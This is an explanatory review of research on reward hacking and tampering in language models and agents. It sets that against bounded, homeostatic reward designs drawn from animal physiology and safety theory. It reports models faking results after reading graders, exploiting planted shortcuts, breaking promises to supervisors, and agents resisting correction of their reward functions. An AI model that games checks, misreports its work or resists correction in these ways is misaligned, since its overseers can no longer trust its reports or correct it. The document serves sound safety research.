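In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early study of tampering in language models, Denison and colleagues tested whether models that learn simple kinds of gaming go on to tamper with their own reward. Some did, in under 1 per cent of attempts. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues review this kind of evidence for systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They note that the tampering persisted despite standard countermeasures, but that nobody had confirmed it emerges under natural conditions. They rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a judgement about its quality and direction rather than a probability.

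Later models had more opportunities to cheat because they could run programs and edit files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. A grader outside the models' workspace marked each result pass or fail, and separate rules flagged cheating in the record of each run. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

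Only part of this cheating was tampering, which Thaman defines as changing the code or files that determine what the evaluation measures. Tampering was among the main kinds of cheating for OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Across all models, 31 per cent of cheating was skipping or faking required steps, and 24 per cent was using leaked information such as precomputed answers. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its performance. It read the checking program, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

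All the models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. These versions had the same opportunities for cheating, but the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This fits the calculation for the household robot, which showed that under a fixed ceiling, the motive to tamper grows as honest work becomes more laborious or less likely to succeed. Thaman made cheating harder by protecting the grading files and checking each step. The average rate of cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed.

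In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had hacked the reward in 57.1 per cent of runs. The agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The rate isn't comparable with Thaman's, because these tasks were designed to tempt the agents and exploiting a planted shortcut doesn't necessarily involve tampering.

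Cheating on a test doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward, since it may be repeating habits that earned reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

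They used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. The same trend appeared on some other coding and alignment tasks. A model that aims at its grader's approval has a reason to tamper if it can, although none of these results required tampering.

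### Language models in safety grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. Some of these environments have both an observed reward and a hidden reward, which is the intended one.

One environment, Tomato Watering, tests whether the agent will fake the reading. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can instead use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each.

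| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps suggest that three of the models benefited from the bucket. The benefit may have been accidental, because the prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. The models' rewards were also far below the observed maximum of about 55, so they were hardly exploiting the bucket systematically.

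Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, though not on Tomato Watering. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which raised their observed reward to about 22 and left their hidden reward near 0. The 50-step limit bounded the total reward but did not discourage this farming.

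The untrained Qwen2.5 models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap, so training on the observed reward produced it. A small entropy bonus, which encourages varied behaviour, left the models with the same strategies, and one ten times larger made their output incoherent. The trained models failed by settling on one strategy too soon, whereas Metoyer's agents acted almost at random.

### A case where bounded rewards helped

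The best evidence for bounded rewards comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score with no fixed upper limit, and the language model learns to raise that score. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

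Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They subtract the score of a reference answer, r₀, from the score of the new answer, r, and apply the sigmoid function:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Raising the score from 5 to 10 points above the reference adds less than 0.007 to the reward, whereas it would add 5 if the original score were used as the reward.

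During training, they measured the reward model's score and the win rate, which is how often a separate language model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. With the original scores, the win rate fell as the score rose. The table gives Gemma2-2B's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark, after one pass through the training data. The win rates are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers.

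| Treatment of the score | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1% |
| Clipping | One standard deviation either side of the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | At most 0, with no lower limit | 47.6% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

A limit alone was therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking. Clipping may have failed because its upper limit rises with the average score. A fixed ceiling of 5 points reduced over-optimization. But a sigmoid that was almost flat at first and then rose abruptly led to reward hacking later in training, even though it had the same bounds as the successful one.

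Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more stable learning. PPO, the algorithm they used here, relies on a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. It also did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage was keeping the model good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

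The language model in these experiments could exploit the reward model only by writing answers that scored too high, such as needlessly long ones. This is over-optimization rather than tampering, because the language model could not change the reward model or interfere with its input. The sigmoid helps by giving extreme scores little more reward than good ones, but it keeps the order of the answers the same. A model that could write its own score would therefore still earn more by doing so. An honest answer one point above the reference earns 0.73, and a faked score could earn almost 1.

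### Keeping a quantity near a target

All these rewards have a ceiling, but none of them penalizes excess. Pihlakas's case for homeostatic agents requires a goal that does, and in *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such a goal. They ran each test ten times on each of two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest test, the model has to keep a level near a target. At every step, the level drifts randomly, falling by 1 unit on average, and the model chooses how much to add. Each unit it adds earns 1 point. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. The prompt explains the rules and includes the full history of actions and rewards. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

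The models did much worse with two independent levels. Typically, a model controlled both for a while and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, but one finished 227 units too high. In another, it added 315 units at step 97 to a level that was already about 10,000 above its target. It received 315 points for the addition and a penalty of more than 100,000.

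In a separate test, the model had two open-ended goals with diminishing returns and could collect at most 10 units per step in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with 1,076 units of one resource and 154 of the other, having collected only the first for 90 steps. By then, another unit of the neglected resource would have earned about seven times as much as another unit of the first.

These failures aren't wireheading, because the models couldn't alter the readings, and they aren't successful reward hacking, because the models lost reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare them to runaway optimization but also suggest that the models were imitating their own earlier actions. Imitation would explain the run that ended about 11,000 units above the target well. The amounts in that run went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and eventually reached 325, which is how a text predictor might continue a number sequence.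 Pihlakas and Kuriakose haven't tested their explanations, and they report selected runs instead of overall failure rates.

### If the model ignores the limit

A ceiling weakens the motive to tamper only if the agent's own aims have that ceiling. If a language model is told to keep a level near 100 but consistently acts as if more were always better, the risk of failure it will accept depends on its actual aim, not its instructions, and it could accept as much risk as the unbounded robot. A model that is only continuing a pattern has no motive to tamper, but the target doesn't restrain it either.

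The sigmoid ceiling in the training program limits how much any answer can change the model, whatever the model is pursuing, whereas an instruction to stop at a target works only if the model follows it.

Capping rewards during training also doesn't guarantee that the model's objective will be capped. Suppose one model's objective is to pass each test and another's is to get the highest score it can. If a pass is the highest score available, both give the same answers and receive the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either objective. The models would behave differently only if a higher score became possible, for example through tampering.

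Short tests might miss failures, since some BioBlue runs went well for dozens of steps before failing. A limit enforced outside the model is more dependable. In the test with two open-ended goals, the program rejected any choice above 10 units, so even a model that ignored one goal could add only 10 units per step to the other. The test with two target levels had no such limit, and GPT-4o mini reached 325.

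## What ties a sensed need to a real one

A calorie-free sweetener can fool animals even though their drives are satiable. But unlike the household robot, animals also have a second measure of the same need, which is slower and harder to fool.

### Taste and satiety

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal's reward comes from its estimate of a food's effect, made by taste and smell, while its hunger follows the real effect:

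reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

next internal state = H + K

Here D is the drive, H is the animal's internal state, K is the real effect of the food and K̂ is the estimate.

They use the model to explain an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for a drink. The experimenters disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. For one group, each peck at the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. For the other, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved their thirst just as well.

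In related tests, experimenters varied how much of the water went through the mouth and how much went directly into the stomach. The animals stopped after the same total amount regardless of the split. Water delivered directly to the stomach therefore satisfies thirst without rewarding the action that delivered it. In the model, saccharin does the opposite, rewarding the action without satisfying a need.

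| What the animal gets | Estimated effect | Real effect | Rewarding? | Satisfying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water by mouth | Full | Full | Yes | Yes |
| Water into the stomach | None | Full | No | Yes |
| Saccharin by mouth | Some | None | Yes | No |

Animals can be harmed by underestimating or overestimating how much an outcome will meet a need. In the simulation of the stomach group, the animals stayed thirsty even though one peck would have brought relief. Saccharin tastes nourishing, so animals work for it and remain hungry. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their central theorem, which equates earning reward with staying near the set-points, holds only if these estimates are right on average.

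The slower measure limits some of these errors. An animal that thinks each mouthful of real food is worth twice its true value still stops eating close to its set-point, because its hunger follows the food it has absorbed. Keramati and Gutkin add that animals may learn to correct their estimates of a food's value.

But if the estimate stays wrong, the slower measure can make a fake more rewarding. Suppose an animal is 50 units short of energy, its drive equals that shortage, and each sip of calorie-free sweetened water tastes like 10 units of energy. The first sip gives a reward of 50 − 40 = 10. Because the sip supplies no energy, the next one also starts from a drive of 50 and gives another 10. A hundred sips give a total reward of 1,000, twenty times the starting drive.

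The ceiling on total reward no longer holds because its proof assumes that the drive after one step equals the drive before the next, which isn't true here. It is true for the household robot when it bridges its contacts, because the same faked reading sets both values, so the robot can earn no more than its starting drive. A designer who added an accurate hunger gauge but still based reward on an uncorrected estimate of each meal would lose the ceiling.

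### When the set-point moves

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) apply the same theory to a drug that acts on the regulated quantity itself. They propose that the brain regulates an internal variable, probably linked to dopamine's effects in the striatum. Cocaine quickly raises this variable towards its set-point, so it rewards a deprived animal much as food does. Each dose also raises the set-point slightly, and the set-point falls back slowly when the animal goes without the drug.

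Within a session, rats taking cocaine behave as if they had a satiable drive. They press the lever rapidly at first, then settle into a steady rate. When the doses are larger, they take fewer, and their total intake hardly changes.

Rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours gradually increased theirs over days until it was 200 per cent higher. In the model, the set-point recovers fully during the 23 hours after a short session, but not during the 18 hours after a long one. A higher set-point requires more cocaine because the body clears a roughly constant share of whatever is present, so keeping twice as much in the body takes twice as much per hour. In the simulations, intake neither rose nor recovered when access lasted about three hours a day.

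A drive can thus be satiable at every moment even as the amount needed to satisfy it rises each week. Cocaine raises the rat's set-point and so leaves it needing more. A robot with a flat battery would gain from the opposite change, lowering its set-point to its current charge.

Keramati and colleagues tested two of the model's predictions. They gave 21 rats doses of 1 milligram for an hour, then cut the dose to 0.125 milligrams without a signal. The model predicts a short burst of rapid pressing after the cut, because the rats have let the variable fall, expecting another large dose. Earlier homeostatic models predicted only a faster steady rate. The first two intervals after the cut were significantly shorter than later ones, as the new model predicts. In earlier data from 17 rats, those that started taking cocaine at lower doses also reached higher maximum rates, which fits the idea that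 they had higher set-points.

These tests support regulation around a set-point more directly than they support a moving set-point. Keramati and colleagues call their account of the brain mechanism preliminary. A fall in the normal level of dopamine could be an obvious explanation for a growing need, but researchers have not found such a fall after rats escalate their intake.

The model also implies that cocaine is worthless to an animal already at its set-point. Yet most laboratory rats learn to take it if the dose is high enough. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages deprive the rats of stimulation, and cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats living together in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone in standard cages. If this explanation is right, the rats resemble the household robot, which has almost no incentive to fake satisfaction when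 it can easily satisfy its need honestly.

Designers can choose what an artificial agent computes reward from, whereas a rat has no such choice about its own brain. Several proposals change how an agent's action leads to a sensor reading and then to a reward.

### Judging plans by the present rule

An agent that scores every future by its present reward function has no motive to rewrite that function, though it may still fake the readings. Everitt and colleagues show that this protection needs three assumptions:

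1. The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It gives the agent no information about how the world will change.
3. The reward for a situation depends on the situation, not on which reward function is installed at the time.

The robots that raised their set-points to get to the front of the charging queue violated the first assumption. A robot might violate the second by changing its set-point to see how its owner reacts, if the reaction would reveal when the owner plans to be out.

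Even when the assumptions hold, the agent can undo its own work. If its designers correct its reward function halfway through a task, it may carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out to make room for diamonds. Designers also have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm may determine which kind they get. Some versions of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for future changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may ignore them.

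Another design lets an agent plan for corrections without trying to steer them. The agent predicts which reward function its designers would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its mistaken preference for rocks, so it collects diamonds. A household robot with this design would use the set-point its owner would have chosen if the robot had waited by the charger, so changing the number in its memory would gain it nothing. But the prediction may take a lot of computing, and the robot might ignore a genuine correction that the owner would not have made if it had stayed by the charger.

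None of these arguments requires a ceiling on reward. But a ceiling does limit how hard an agent that anticipates the effects of correction will resist it, while an unbounded objective sets no such limit. With a per-minute penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the household robot would lose 2,000 points by its present rule if someone lowered its set-point from 100 to 80. It couldn't lose more than 10,000 from any change of set-point, because its drive can't exceed 100.

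### Rewarding the inferred state

Hibbard proposes computing utility from a learned model of the world. This removes the motive for faking readings, because the reward then depends on the charge the agent infers rather than on the sensor reading.

Suppose the household robot had a full battery when it bridged its contacts yesterday, and it normally uses 40 points of charge a day. The sensor reads 100, but the robot remembers bridging the contacts and infers a charge of 60. Its drive is therefore 40, and it should go to the charger.

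Hibbard gives an example with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 at each step where it correctly names the state of the third, which it can work out from what it saw one step earlier. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1 per cent of the time. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, as it could with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

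If the agent overwrites its observations, it misses the exceptions, and its guesses gradually get worse. The rules of the example imply that if it keeps watching, it can name the hidden variable correctly every time, but after 70 steps of overwriting, it can do so only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its observations alone.

In this example, Hibbard's agent avoids the delusion box because it needs accurate information to gain utility. The agent's utility never exceeds 1, but that ceiling doesn't explain the result, because Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent has the same ceiling and uses the box.

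Hibbard acknowledges that the need for information can disappear. An agent that has learned how a fully predictable world works has no further use for its observations. A robot whose battery lost exactly 40 points a day could recharge on a schedule and let its gauge fail. It still wouldn't gain by faking the reading, but it would have no reason to prevent an accidental false reading. The robot has reason to work on a better estimate of its battery level only if that estimate might change when it recharges.

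Hibbard also demonstrates his approach with examples instead of proving it for a broad class of agents. The designers have to describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like. For example, a utility function might give 1 point when a person named John Smith is healthy. The agent then has to find matches for John Smith and his health in its own model, and it may find nothing suitable or the wrong thing.

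In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short follow-up, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about errors that harm the agent by its own standards, but it is less reassuring about errors that raise its score, because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick plans that its model overrates. An animal rewarded by saccharin makes an error of this kind, since its reward already comes from an inference about the food.

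Everitt and colleagues examine a similar design, in which the reward function computes reward from the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has observed and done. They conclude that this solves the problem of faked readings only if the reward function correctly infers from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If it mistakenly rewards some belief states, the agent has a reason to enter them.

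Training can also change how an agent stores a belief. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.1) might at first mean that the agent is 90 per cent sure its battery is full, but after more training the same belief might be stored as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then score a full battery as a flat one and reward the opposite behaviour. If the agent anticipates this, it may try to stop its model from changing. Everitt and colleagues avoid this incentive by using an agent that plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions.

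The agent's observations also have to depend on the real state of the world at least some of the time. In the grid world where an agent can paste fake diamonds into its view, the agent starts with a clear view and can later restore it, so tracking the real diamonds helps a model predict what the agent will observe. Tracking the real charge would not help a household robot's model in this way if nothing the robot ever observed depended on that charge. If the robot's wheels turned more slowly at low charge, their speed would provide some evidence.

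A ceiling on reward limits how much the robot can gain from an error in its inferred state. If its model wrongly infers a full battery in one corner of the house, standing there can reduce its drive no more than charging would. If reward instead rose without limit with the inferred charge, a glitch that produced an inferred charge of a million would yield far more reward than any real charger. But a ceiling doesn't make the inferred state more accurate, so a robot with capped reward will still go to the corner if it is closer than the charger.

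### Treating reward as evidence

The designers may not know how to write down what they want. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. It starts with a list of candidate functions and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities as it receives rewards.

This isn't enough to prevent tampering, because an agent can tamper with evidence as well as with reward. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent considers two functions:

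| Candidate function | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is good | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose deliberately and jam its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is inconsistent with the first function, so the agent concludes that the second function must be right and that it has done as well as possible. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

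To block the plan, Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict both the reward it will receive in any situation and the reward it should receive there, according to the candidate functions and their probabilities. The two predictions agree as long as the sensor works. The agent may take an action only if they would still agree in every situation that could result.

Jamming the sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 after losing, but that reward has a probability of only 1/3 under the candidate functions. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent values each outcome by the average of the candidate functions, weighted by the probabilities it gave them before acting. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent avoids losing.

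The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's estimate of how likely there is to be milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

They also ran a small simulation with five ordinary situations and four sensor conditions, in which the sensor was working, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. Under most settings, the agent with the two predictions was allowed to choose only a working sensor.

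With this method, designers don't have to list every way to tamper, but they need candidate functions and probabilities that match the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest estimating these from a few situations where designers are sure the sensor works. In the simulation, two well-chosen situations were enough for ten candidate functions. How well this works with infinitely many candidates or only approximate agreement is an open question.

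The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, which is a serious limitation for a robot whose needs recur. Suppose the battery is full and every candidate function gives a full battery the highest reward. Bridging the contacts at that moment passes the test, because the reward the robot expects to receive matches the reward the candidate functions assign. The two differ only later, as the battery drains while the reading stays at 100. A version for homeostatic agents would have to test the whole future that an action leads to.

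A ceiling on reward plays only a technical role here. Everitt and Hutter assume bounded rewards when there are infinitely many possible values, so that the averages exist. In their simulation, a ceiling of 3 did not deter the ordinary agent from wireheading. A satiable objective can even weaken the one-step test, because the robot whose fake passes the test is the fully satisfied one.

### A price on tampering

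Designers can leave the reward as it is and subtract points whenever the agent tampers. Metoyer did this, and a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for every agent to learn its task. A ceiling on the reward helps most with this approach because it lets designers calculate a penalty that is always large enough, as with Holtman's penalties.

Suppose a robot gets drive-reduction reward, has no penalty for effort, and has a drive that stays between 0 and 100. Its return is at most its starting drive, D₀, and at least D₀ − 100, which it would get if its drive went straight to 100 and stayed there. The best and worst policies therefore differ by at most 100 points, so a tampering penalty slightly above 100 deters tampering whatever the robot's starting drive or discount factor. If the robot instead loses points each minute equal to its current drive, and its discount factor is 0.99, the same reasoning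 gives a tampering penalty of 10,000.

The penalty for faking relief has to be large enough to deter the robot when its drive is strongest, because a stronger drive gives it more reason to fake. A penalty of 30 points deters a robot from faking relief from a drive of 20, but may not deter it when the drive is 80.

Rats show a similar pattern. After some rats had escalated their cocaine intake, experimenters gave electric shocks along with the drug. Within 45 minutes, both the rats used to short sessions and those used to long ones took much less. When the shocks stopped, the long-session rats quickly returned to their old rate, while the short-session rats still took less after three further sessions. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the shock subtracts a fixed amount from the drug's reward, but that reward grows with the distance from the set-point. Rats with raised set-points therefore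 still press for the drug occasionally and discover that the shocks have stopped.

The penalty needed to deter tampering also depends on how often the designers detect it, and bounding the objective doesn't make detection easier. If they catch one attempt in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large. Metoyer's program detected every press because the button was one of the agent's actions. A real robot could tamper in ways its designers hadn't thought of, and a robot that can reach the wires behind one panel might also reach the alarm. The designers would then have to protect the alarm's reading as well as the battery's.

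### Signals that guide without rewarding

The remaining approach uses the battery reading to adjust the robot's behavior but keeps the reading out of the reward. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes something close to this. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition. The framework has one module that keeps internal variables within safe ranges, one that anticipates trouble and one that explores.

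The anticipating module adds up predicted threats to the agent's condition, such as a battery close to its limit, and gives less weight to distant ones. Candia-Rivera specifies that the agent should not optimize this total. The total instead makes the agent more cautious, more inclined to gather information, or less willing to take certain actions before anything has gone wrong.

He similarly lets the internal variables set how randomly the agent chooses. The probability of choosing an action with value Q is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a higher temperature, τ, makes the choice more random. Suppose the robot has two possible actions, worth 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 it chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99 per cent of the time. A low battery could lower the temperature, making the robot less likely to choose the worse action.

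If the reading only adjusts the temperature, a reading of 100 gives the robot no direct reward. But the reading still affects the robot's later choices, and through them its reward for chores. If the robot foresees that a low reading will make it choose better actions, it can gain by faking a flat battery.

Removing the motive to tamper also doesn't make the signal accurate. If the sensor accidentally gets stuck at 100, the robot will take risks even when its battery is flat. Candia-Rivera lists unsafe exploration as a possible failure if the internal limits stop working.

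His full framework doesn't keep the internal signals out of the objective either. The agent's reward is

task reward − λ × deviation cost

where the deviation cost measures how far the internal variables are from their preferred ranges and λ sets its weight. An agent that fakes good readings avoids this cost, so it has the usual motive to tamper. When the framework combines the three modules, it also chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of their scores. The anticipating module contributes one of those scores, which brings it back into what the agent maximizes.

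A ceiling on the task reward is useful here for a different reason, because it can keep success at a task from making up for severe internal damage, as Candia-Rivera hopes. Subtracting a penalty for damage ensures this only if the task reward can't exceed the penalty. If the worst damage subtracts 100 points, a task worth at most 50 can't outweigh it, but one worth 1,000 can. The ceiling protects the robot's battery only while the readings are accurate.

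The proposal includes no experiments. Candia-Rivera suggests exposing agents to overloaded motors, noisy sensors and scarce resources, then removing one or two modules to see what each contributes. None of these tests lets an agent change its own readings. Adding a reset button like Metoyer's would show whether agents learn to avoid the deviation penalty without protecting their internal condition.
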